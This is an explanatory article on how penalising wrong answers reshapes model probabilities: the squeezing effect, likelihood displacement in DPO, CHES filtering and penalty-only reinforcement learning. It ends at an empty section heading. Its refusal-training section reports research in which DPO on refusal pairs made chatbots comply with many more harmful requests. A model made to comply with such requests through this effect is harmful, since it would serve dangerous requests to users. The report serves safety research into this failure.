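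To make matched positives, a person or model has to identify which changes preserve the meaning. TripletCLIP, another method for training CLIP, suggests a way around this. It generates a synthetic image to match each altered caption, so a caption that is wrong for the original image is right for the new one. In principle, this removes the shortcut of rejecting captions just because they have been altered.

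## Where does the probability go when a wrong answer is pushed down?

When training lowers the probability of a wrong answer, other answers must gain, because the probabilities add up to one. Which ones gain depends on how likely the wrong answer was. If it was the most likely answer, the alternatives tend to share what it loses. If it was very unlikely, nearly all the gain goes to the most likely answer, and the rest can lose probability too, even when one of them is right. With preference pairs, the usual loss can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely. In one experiment, models trained only to refuse harmful requests ended up refusing far fewer of them.

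### One penalty, four answers

Suppose a model gives four answers, A to D, probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and training takes one step of size 1 to lower log p for one of them. The step lowers the penalised answer's logit by 1 − p and raises each of the other logits by the probability of its own answer.

| Answer | Start | Logit change if D is wrong | Result | Logit change if A is wrong | Result |
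|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.71 | −0.40 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.21 | +0.25 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.07 | +0.10 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.01 | +0.05 | 0.06 |

Penalising D also lowers the probabilities of B and C, even though their logits rise. Raising a logit by x multiplies the answer's weight in the softmax by e^x, and the softmax then divides each weight by the new total. Here the total grows by a factor of 1.54, A's weight by 1.82, B's by 1.28 and C's by 1.11, so only A's probability rises. D's probability falls by less than 0.04 while A's rises by 0.11, so about two-thirds of A's gain comes from B and C. If B is the right answer, penalising D makes B less likely.

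Penalising A shrinks the largest weight, and the total falls to 0.89 of its old size. B, C and D each make up a larger share of that total, so all three gain probability.

For small steps, another answer gains probability if and only if its current probability exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities minus the penalised answer's probability. The squares here sum to 0.435, so when training penalises D, the threshold is 0.385 and only A exceeds it. When training penalises A, the threshold is negative, so every other answer gains.

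The choice of penalty affects the size of these changes but not their direction. The unlikelihood loss, for example, would push on D only a nineteenth as hard.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the term "squeezing effect" for what happens to the probabilities when training penalises a wrong answer. They proved that, in a simple softmax classifier, the probability of the penalised option always falls and that of the most likely other option always rises. The effect on the remaining options depends on the distribution. Those options lose more probability when the model is already confident in one option, and even more when the penalised option was very unlikely.

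Ren and Sutherland tested the effect of penalising one option in a classifier with 50. When every option had a probability of about 2%, the penalised option's probability spread evenly over the others. They then used a classifier that strongly favoured options 5 to 11. Penalising option 11, the most probable, moved probability to options 6, 9 and 10 and left the rest almost unchanged. Penalising option 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, sharply raised the probability of option 11 and lowered that of every other option, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was even clearer with 1,000 options, and a language model typically chooses among more than 50,000 tokens.

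Ren and Sutherland looked for the same pattern in language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights, trained with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs. Other models or people had written the responses, so the trained model often gave even the preferred ones a low probability. During training, the log-probability fell for the preferred and rejected responses, rewordings of both, and unrelated sentences. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's current top-ranked token at every position in each preferred response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

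This shows that the predictions became much more concentrated, as the theory predicts. It is weaker evidence that the original top predictions gained probability, because the measure always uses the current top prediction, which may have changed. Models trained for longer on preferred responses before DPO had more concentrated predictions at the start of DPO, and the probability of the other responses then fell faster.

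Their remedy was to train the model to imitate both responses in each pair, including the rejected one, before DPO. DPO then pushes down a response that is already likely under the model, which is closer to penalising A than D. They compared this with the standard method on a model with 1.8 billion weights, using two language models as judges.

| Passes of DPO | Wins for the remedy, ChatGPT as judge | Wins for the remedy, Claude as judge |
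|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Training the model to imitate the rejected responses made it slightly worse at first but gave it an advantage after DPO. The size of that advantage depends heavily on the judge.

### A loss that depends only on the gap

For a prompt with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] ).

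Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy (usually the model before DPO), and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The constant β controls how far the model may move from the reference.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 20% and the rejected one 10%. At the start of training, the terms in the square brackets cancel and the loss is 0.693. If training raises the preferred response to 40% and lowers the rejected one to 5%, the ratio between them grows from 2 to 8, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626. Suppose instead that the preferred response drops to 10% and the rejected one to 1.25%. The ratio is again 8 and the loss 0.626, although the preferred response has lost half its probability and other responses now hold nearly 89% of the total.

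*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred response becomes less likely during training even though its lead over the rejected one grows. The paper's analysis covers any loss that depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, including those of several DPO variants.

The loss allows displacement but doesn't explain why it happens, and squeezing can't fully explain it either. If the four answers above are single tokens and DPO prefers B to D, the push up on B lowers the logits of A and C a little, and the push down on D raises them by the same amount, so they don't change. A step of size 1 raises B's logit by 1 and lowers D's by 1, which increases B's probability from 0.25 to 0.49. In this calculation the preferred token always gains probability, however unlikely the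 rejected one was.

Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but point out that it requires both responses to have the same preceding text. Two long responses soon diverge, and after that nothing offsets the penalty on each rejected token, so squeezing can dominate. If this divergence were the only cause of displacement, displacement should disappear when each response is a single token.

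### Why preferring "No" to "Never" can promote "Yes"

The probability moves to other outputs. Razin and colleagues used prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees, with one token as the answer. They first trained three models to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

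| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
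| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

The "other forms" differ only in capitals or a leading space, so moving probability to them is harmless. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. In one catastrophic case, a model trained to say "No" said "Yes" instead, which happened when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

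This happens because a network computes every token's logit from the same hidden embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt. Each token has its own list, the unembedding, and the network multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results to get the token's logit. DPO therefore can't adjust one logit alone. It shifts the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points that way.

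Suppose each unembedding is a single number that roughly measures agreement: −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The direction for preferring "No" to "Never" is −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards agreement. A step of size 1 in that direction changes the logit of "No" by −1, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +1. If the three began at 85%, 5% and 10%, they end at about 53%, 1% and 46%. "No" was 17 times as likely as "Never" and is now 46 times as likely, as DPO requires, but most of the probability "No" lost has gone to "Yes". Real unembeddings have thousands of numbers, and training changes them too, which tends to help the preferred token. But the subtraction still cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, which is most of what the developer wanted.

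### Which pairs do the damage?

With longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well, because the model computes a new one at every token. Razin and colleagues derived a score from this, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let h⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the preferred response and h⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = h⁺ · h⁻ − h⁺ · h⁺,

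where the dot is the same product of two lists that gives a logit. A high score means that the rejected response overlaps with the preferred one by more than the preferred one overlaps with itself. If h⁺ is (2, 0), a rejected response with h⁻ of (3, 1) scores 6 − 4 = 2, and one with (0, 2) scores 0 − 4 = −4. The theory predicts that pairs like the one scoring 2 will drag the preferred response down. The formula simplifies the theorem behind it, whose coefficients vary from −2 to 2. Razin and colleagues found them mostly positive in practice and set them all to 1.

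To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets and trained models with DPO on groups of 512 pairs from the bottom, the top and three points in between. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, while in the lowest-scoring group that probability rose. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, failed to predict displacement, so pairs with similar wording are not necessarily the ones that cause it.

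The raw score also rises when the rejected response is longer than the preferred one, because nearly all hidden embeddings in current models overlap somewhat and a longer response adds more of them. Razin and colleagues therefore divided by length when filtering.

### Training to refuse, and getting compliance

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chatbots, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, better at refusing harmful requests. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, and had each chatbot write two responses per prompt. A judge model marked which responses were refusals, and a refusal was always preferred over a non-refusal. When both responses were of the same type, a separate reward model chose the preferred one. The chatbots already refused most of the requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals.

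After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The training did not reward helpfulness, so the drops were not a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness. Pushing one refusal away from another, like pushing "No" away from "Never", removes part of what makes both of them refusals.

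The result also suggests that on-policy data isn't always enough to prevent harm. Ren and Sutherland's theory suggests that penalizing rejected responses does less harm when the model wrote them, because they start out fairly likely. Here the chatbots had written both the preferred and the rejected responses, and the training still backfired.

Refusal rates also fell after training only on pairs in which both responses complied with the request, so pairs of refusals were not the only cause. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower CHES scores.

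### Filter the pairs or add a supervised term?

One remedy is to remove the similar pairs. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose. Another is to add the ordinary loss on the preferred response, so that training no longer depends on the gap alone. This also prevented the drop in refusal rates, but raised them less than filtering did. Training on a separate set of human-labelled responses from a variety of models avoided the problem without either remedy.

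Discarding 95% of the pairs is a serious drawback for a general chatbot, because its developers need those pairs to teach it other things. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by CHES helps with ordinary instructions.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, propose keeping the difficult pairs but training only on their preferred responses. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to pairs with clearly different quality ratings, from the largest difference to the smallest. It then uses the ordinary supervised loss on the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5 points. The table gives win rates in percent for Llama-3-8B on two tests of chatbot answers. SelectiveDPO, a rival method, discards difficult pairs.

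| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |

MixDPO was clearly ahead on AlpacaEval 2 but behind on Arena-Hard, so the paper is too generous in calling its gains consistent. MixDPO is also sensitive to the cut-off. Using the supervised loss on every pair that differs by less than 1.5 points, about half of the data, lowered the length-adjusted score to 3.8, well below plain DPO.

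In a more direct comparison, Pang and colleagues kept the DPO stage identical and varied only what they did with the difficult pairs afterwards. Supervised training on those pairs gave a better length-adjusted score than discarding them. But the study sorted pairs by rating, not by similarity inside the model. Two very different answers can both earn a 7, and such a pair may have a low CHES score. The result is therefore a reason not to discard pairs with similar ratings, but it isn't evidence against filtering by CHES.

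### When does displacement matter?

Because developers have used DPO successfully on many chatbots, Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign. A preferred response in a dataset is one wording among many, so a model can move away from it and still give an equally good answer, as the models above did when they moved from "Yes" to "yes". A falling log-probability is therefore a reason to check what the model now writes, but it doesn't prove damage. That check was easy in the refusal experiment, because a judge could sort every response into one of two types. In open-ended writing, it is much harder to tell whether the responses that gained probability are worse.

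*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) examines why DPO improves a model's writing despite displacement. It attributes displacement to the loss not accounting for responses outside the pair, and adds a term meant to conserve the pair's combined probability. In the earlier example, the two responses began with 30% between them. If they had to keep that 30%, raising their ratio to 8 would put the preferred response at 26.7% and the rejected one at 3.3%, so the preferred response would have to gain probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

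### Models that describe images

The two captions in a preference pair for an image model often share most of their words. Both may mention the dog, the sofa and the window, and differ only in the dog's colour. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACPO* that pushing down the rejected caption also pushes down the correct words it shares with the preferred one, so the model guesses from what usually appears in text instead of using the image.

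Researchers trained InternVL3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, on about 320,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) lowered its score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, from 88.48 to 86.89. Their own method raised the score to 89.22. It multiplies the rejected response's term in the loss by a factor that shrinks once the gap between the two responses reaches a target, so training stops pushing the rejected response down.

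Their account of the cause is less certain than the improvement. They track β log(π/π₀), which DPO treats as a response's reward and which is above zero when the response is more likely than it was under the reference model. Under ordinary DPO, the preferred responses' reward rose, then declined to about +2, while the rejected responses' reward fell to −25. With the new method, the figures were about +10 and −20. The preferred responses under ordinary DPO had therefore lost part of an earlier gain but were still more likely than they were under the reference model, which is milder than the displacement that Razin and colleagues define. The training data are also private, which makes the result hard to check.

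Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, start from squeezing instead and reduce the penalty when the rejected response is already unlikely. The weight on the rejected term is σ((ℓ − ℓ₀)/τ), where ℓ is the response's average log-probability per token, ℓ₀ is the value of ℓ at which the weight is one half, and τ controls how gradually the weight changes. For the four single-token answers, with ℓ₀ at log 0.10 and τ at 1, the weight would be 0.86 for A and 0.33 for D.

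With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, this method scored 89.6 on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. Supervised training alone scored 86.2, and ordinary DPO scored 84.9, no better than the model before this training. Zhang and colleagues say the method's preliminary stage keeps the negatives from becoming too unlikely, much like Ren and Sutherland's remedy. But their printed formula does the reverse, adding a penalty only when the negatives become too likely, so it is unclear what that stage contributes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) applies a similar fading penalty to language models.

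### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning penalises only answers that the model has just produced, so it seldom penalises a very unlikely one. That avoids the worst case, but the likeliest alternative still gets the largest boost to its logit. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves this for GRPO, and *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that, in reasoning, most of the boost therefore goes to the dominant next step and almost none to a valid but unusual one. In a small simulation, *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that a penalty on a concentrated distribution raised the probability of the top option and lowered that of the others, including the right one.

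In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in full-scale training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on up to 10,000 mathematics questions and, every 100 steps, measured its pass@128 on a contest. Pass@128 didn't rise steadily with more training, whatever the number of questions. They attribute this to squeezing, but the measurement can't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the rewards, which also concentrate probability on solutions the model already favours.

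Their remedy alternates GRPO with training the model to imitate its own earlier solutions, especially those to which it had assigned low probability, including wrong ones. This resembles the step Ren and Sutherland added before DPO, but it is repeated throughout training. On BRUMO, a mathematics contest for high-school students hosted by Brown University, the remedy raised the pass@128 of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more of the contest's 30 problems.

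## Does penalising wrong answers alone improve reasoning?

Penalising wrong answers alone can improve mathematical reasoning almost as much as full reinforcement learning does, but only in some models. Zhu and colleagues got this result in 2025 with two Qwen models. In later experiments by other researchers, similar training made some models less accurate and made one produce garbled text. Penalties seem to work best when the model already gives right answers fairly often, and adding a small reward for those answers usually improves the results a little.

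### From a checker to an advantage

A checker gives each attempt at a problem a reward, but GRPO doesn't train on that reward directly. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each one with the rest of the group. The result is the attempt's advantage,

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.

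Suppose a model tries 17 + 25 eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives each right attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If the model had been right six times out of eight, the advantages would be +0.58 and −1.73. GRPO therefore gives the most weight per attempt to the rarer outcome, which is a right answer to a hard problem or a wrong answer to an easy one. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

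PPO instead compares the reward with a prediction from a second network, which lets it give different tokens in one response different advantages.

### Two halves of one objective

With rewards of +1 and −1, the expected reward is the probability of a right answer minus the probability of a wrong one. Zhu and colleagues trained on each of these two terms separately. Positive sample reinforcement updates the model only on its right attempts, and negative sample reinforcement (NSR) only on its wrong ones. Both use the raw rewards, because when every reward is −1, subtracting the mean makes them all zero and the model learns nothing.

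Since the two probabilities add up to one, raising the first and lowering the second are the same goal. The two halves also give the same update when averaged over every attempt the model might make, ignoring refinements such as limits on step size. In the earlier sum, where 42 has a probability of 73% and 32 has 27%, either half raises the logit of 42 by an average of 0.20 per attempt and lowers that of 32 by 0.19. But training uses a limited number of attempts, and the individual updates that make up those averages are very different.

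Suppose a model gives two correct answers, "42" and "forty-two", a probability of 40% each, and a wrong answer, "32", a probability of 20%. If the model answers "42", the reward raises that answer's logit by 0.6 and lowers the logit of "forty-two" by 0.4. The model is then more likely to answer "42" again, so a lead that began by chance can keep growing. Penalising "32" instead raises the logits of both correct answers by 0.4, so they stay equally likely.

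The comparison reverses if the only right answer has a probability of 5% and many wrong ones share the rest. Rewarding the right answer makes every wrong one less likely, whereas penalising one wrong answer also makes the other wrong ones more likely, often raising their probability by more than that of the right one. Training then needs many attempts before these misplaced increases average out. By this argument, penalties should be more dependable when a model is usually right, and rewards when it is usually wrong.

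### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu and colleagues trained on MATH's 7,500 training problems, sampling eight attempts per problem in batches of 1,024 problems. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a harder contest for American high-school students.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
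| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Penalties plus rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training with penalties alone raised pass@1 by 12.5 points, compared with 13.4 for PPO. It did not change pass@256, while every other method lowered it. The model trained only with rewards lost its advantage over the untrained model by four attempts per problem, when it solved 81.6% of problems and the untrained model solved 83.7%.

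The AIME results at 256 attempts are less impressive than they look, because the contest has only 30 problems. The model trained with penalties alone solved two more than the untrained model, and the model trained with the weighted version solved two more than the one trained with GRPO. The PPO and GRPO runs also included a small penalty for drifting from the original model, which the one-sided runs left out because they did better without it. A gap of a point or less between methods could easily come from that difference.

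The weighted version, Weighted-REINFORCE, gives each right answer a reward of 0.1 and each wrong one −1. It tied with PPO for the best pass@1 on MATH and kept nearly all of the original pass@256.

A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, which can work through problems at length in a "thinking" mode or answer without it. In thinking mode, its pass@1 on MATH was already 94.5. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the other mode, where penalties alone brought it to 94.0 and GRPO to 93.9. Rewards alone did not help and made the MATH results worse. The model clearly had the ability before training, so this is good evidence for their view that penalties refine what a model knows rather than teach it something new. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning with a checker in general. It found that training changed the model's final output probabilities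 but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

### Why penalties preserve variety

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability across possible next tokens. It is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. On problems outside the training set, Zhu and colleagues found that entropy stayed close to its original level under penalties alone and fell quickly under rewards alone, with PPO and GRPO in between. That matches the pass@256 results, since a model that always writes nearly the same solution gains little from extra attempts.

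They explain the difference through the gradients. A wrong solution consists largely of ordinary words that the model was almost sure of, and the factor 1 − p keeps the penalty on each of those words small. As in the earlier calculation, most of the increase in probability goes to plausible alternatives. Penalties for a mistake stop once the model no longer makes it, whereas rewards continue after the model has mastered a problem.

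Adding an entropy bonus is a common way to keep entropy high, but it flattens the distribution regardless of what the model has learned. In the toy sum, a step of size 1 on the bonus lowers the logit of 42, the right answer, by 0.21 because 42 is the most likely answer. It raises the logit of 32 by 0.19 and that of "purple" by 0.02. By contrast, a penalty after the model answers 32 raises the logit of 42 and barely raises that of "purple".

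The gradient account understates how strongly penalties act in practice. Its formula for the push on a penalised token, p(1 − p), comes from a simplified loss. The loss used in the actual training runs divides each token's probability by the probability it had when the model generated it, so the push is 1 − p. An unlikely token in a wrong solution therefore gets almost the full push, and pushing down hard on unlikely tokens produces the squeezing effect.

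### Models that got worse

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics. They added Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the version published at the NeurIPS conference, whose abstract still describes the improvement as consistent. However, according to a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes, every method lowered Llama's scores, and penalties alone lowered them least. If the summary is accurate, the abstract's claim is too broad.

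In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the split between right and wrong answers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and two other models. They compared training on each half with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both.

| Model | Rewards only | Penalties only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
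| Qwen3-8B-Base | Fell sharply, then recovered by guessing answers without working | Fluctuated without steady progress and ended in garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse, though less so on new problems |

Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to penalties that keep moving probability from the most likely tokens to all the others, including irrelevant ones. This is plausible because penalising a top-ranked token raises the probability of every alternative, as in the earlier example with four answers, and little counteracts this shift without rewards for good text.

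The third model's result is harder to explain. The model had learned to reason by imitating solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so it already had plenty of right answers to fall back on. A strong starting model may be necessary for penalties alone to work, but this result suggests it isn't sufficient.

Tang and colleagues also counted short sequences of words in the models' solutions. Models trained on rewards reused the most sequences from earlier correct solutions, and models trained on penalties produced the most new ones. Tang and colleagues interpret the new sequences as the discovery of new reasoning paths, but the count can't establish that, because garbled text would also contain many new sequences.

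For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best results on new problems came from giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones. In practice, this may be close to the one-tenth weight that Zhu and colleagues used. Tang and colleagues scaled advantages, which balance within each group, so a ratio of 0.5 gives right answers half the total weight of wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues scaled raw rewards, so the total depends on how often the model is right. When the model gets five out of six attempts right, five rewards of 0.1 also add up to half of one penalty.

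The effect of penalties depends on which tokens they fall on. Tang and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty on the most likely fifth of tokens in wrong solutions raised entropy, while strengthening it on the least likely fifth lowered entropy, as the squeezing effect predicts. Their method, A3PO, gives extra weight early in training to likely tokens in wrong solutions and unlikely tokens in right ones. It then phases out the extra weight, because keeping it for too long made performance collapse.

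### A reward of zero for being right

*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reduced the training to its simplest form, with one problem, one attempt per round, and the reward itself as the training signal. This resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by trying them.

Small Llama and Qwen models, each trained on one problem with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, learned to solve it every time. One Llama model with a billion weights needed about 200 rounds. Its accuracy on the whole MATH test set also rose from about 2% to about 40%, although its only training problem was a school-level word problem. Such a large gain from one problem again suggests that training mostly brought out existing abilities.

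Hu and colleagues then changed the rewards to 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The models failed to learn even the training problem, and their test accuracy fell in almost every run. Yet subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, and Hu and colleagues note that such a shift barely affects standard bandit methods.

The likely explanation is noise. The Llama model began with about one right answer in ten, so nine rounds in ten pushed it away from one wrong solution and towards a mixture of others, and with only one attempt per round, those errors couldn't cancel out. The bandit result shows that penalties can fail completely under conditions where rewards succeed, but it doesn't refute the result from Zhu and colleagues, because they sampled 8,192 attempts at a time from a model that was usually right.

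Hu and colleagues also mention that other researchers have raised the accuracy of Qwen models with random rewards, so any result that rests on these models calls for caution. An improvement after training on penalties doesn't, by itself, prove that the model learned from the content of its mistakes.

### What penalties do alongside rewards

Most reinforcement learning rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones at the same time, and a penalty may have a different effect when rewards are changing the model too. Wang and colleagues devised a test for this called endpoint probing. They treat the finished model's responses to prompts it didn't train on as the endpoint of training. Then they return to earlier checkpoints and check whether an update on the rewards or on the penalties would have moved the model towards those responses.

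The score is the dot product of two gradients, that of the loss on the final responses and that of the training loss:

δ = ∇L(final responses) · ∇L(training).

A positive score means the update makes the final responses more likely. Because gradients add, the scores for the rewards and the penalties sum to the score for the full update. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient is (2, 1) for the final responses, (1, 1) for the rewards and (−2, 0.5) for the penalties. The rewards score 3 and the penalties −3.5, so the full update scores −0.5 and makes the final responses slightly less likely.

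Wang and colleagues first examined negative preference optimization, which removes unwanted knowledge by training only on negative examples. Its scores were positive throughout, so the penalties consistently moved the model towards its final responses. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' account of penalties used alone, although Wang and colleagues studied forgetting rather than reasoning.

In PPO and GRPO, the rewards moved the models towards their final responses, while the penalties moved them away by a similar amount. The total was slightly below zero for PPO and hovered around zero for GRPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalties keep the model exploring instead of setting a target. That fits the entropy measurements, but a negative score gives only the direction of movement, so it can't show what the model explores or whether the exploration helps. Since training did end at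 those responses, a total near zero also suggests that the score doesn't capture everything that moves the model.

Shared wording may explain some of the opposition. Right and wrong solutions to a problem share most of their words, and so do the final responses. Raising the probability of right solutions makes such text more likely in general, and lowering the probability of wrong ones makes it less likely, regardless of how either affects the reasoning. *ResRL* (2026) treats this overlap as a flaw in NSR. It compares the model's internal representation of a wrong response with those of right ones, and mainly penalises the part that the right ones lack.

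DPO behaved differently again. On prompts similar to the training data, the preferred responses mostly determined the direction of training. On prompts from a related dataset, the preferred responses did so early in training and the rejected ones did later. Removing the contribution of either the preferred or the rejected responses while its score was negative lowered the model's win rate, so an update can be useful even when it points away from the endpoint.

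These findings led Wang and colleagues to vary the strength of the penalties during training. One version for GRPO strengthens the penalties as the model gets every answer right in more groups, when it has the most to gain from exploring further. Their adjusted versions of PPO and GRPO scored higher than the standard ones on the tasks they tried, including chat, mathematics and using software tools.

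### When every attempt is wrong

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because each reward equals the mean and each advantage is zero. The computing time used to generate those attempts is wasted. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that, with 16 attempts per problem, nearly 45% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's groups were all wrong early in training and about 35% were at the end.

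NSR doesn't have this gap, since it gives every wrong answer −1 without comparing it with the other answers. That probably made only a modest difference in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with a pass@8 of 88.4% on the MATH test set, so about 12% of its groups of eight would contain only wrong answers.

Feng and colleagues keep GRPO's comparison but make the penalty depend on confidence. For each wrong response they take c, the typical probability the model gave its tokens (a geometric mean). In an all-wrong group, the penalty is proportional to

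c / (D − c),

where D is twice the highest c in the group. If three wrong responses have confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, D is 1.6 and the penalties are proportional to 1, 0.6 and 0.33. Subtracting the mean, as GRPO does, gives advantages of −0.36, +0.04 and +0.31.

So the method rewards the least confident wrong answer. The reward is meant to make the model spread its attempts more widely when its most confident solutions keep failing, and doesn't imply that the rewarded answer is better. Feng and colleagues treat this as a weak signal and give all-wrong groups a quarter of the normal weight.

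The method, LENS, improved on GRPO at every number of attempts tested. Averaged over two runs, Llama's pass@1 on MATH rose from 54.1 to 56.6 and its pass@16 from 72.7 to 75.3. For Qwen-2.5-3B, pass@1 rose from 67.1 to 68.6 and pass@16 from 82.7 to 84.4. The gains were largest on the hardest problems, where all-wrong groups are most common. Other researchers have tried sampling more attempts at hard problems, which may turn up a right answer, or comparing rewards with something other than the group's mean.

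### Conditions for using penalties alone

The favourable results come from models that could already reach many of the right answers, and they also depend on where the wrong answers came from. Zhu and colleagues trained on-policy, so the penalties faded as mistakes became rare. That doesn't happen with a fixed collection of wrong solutions. Feng and colleagues cite work by Charles Arnal and others, who found that weakening the negative signal can help in off-policy training.

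Another model's mistakes can still be useful alongside right answers. *Harnessing Negative Signals* first trained a model to imitate a teacher's correct solutions, then used the teacher's correct and incorrect solutions together. With 131,000 solutions, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 83.1% on MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems. The second stage worked better than DPO on the same kind of data, but it did not rely on penalties alone.

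Penalties also need a reliable checker, especially in all-wrong groups. If the answer key has a mistake, or the checker rejects "forty-two" when the key has "42", every attempt at that problem may be marked wrong. GRPO then ignores the problem, but NSR penalises all the correct answers, and LENS penalises the most confident ones hardest. This risk is low for mathematics problems with short numerical answers. Zhu and colleagues tested only right-or-wrong rewards, and left open whether their result extends to subjective tasks or to scores for individual steps.

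Even under good conditions, penalties alone seem to help only for a limited time. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline noticeably after hundreds of updates, but not when they included the small reward for right answers. They suggest that penalties alone might serve as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

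## Why does training with penalties sometimes collapse?

Training with penalties can collapse because the loss has no lower limit, because the penalties also apply to correct steps inside wrong answers, or because the model moves too far from the version that produced the training data. In a collapse, a run that had been improving loses most of its accuracy, and the model may write gibberish. Training on right answers alone is more stable but usually produces a less accurate model, so most researchers keep the penalties and try to limit them. Researchers disagree about whether penalties do more damage on unlikely tokens or likely ones.

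### A loss with no floor

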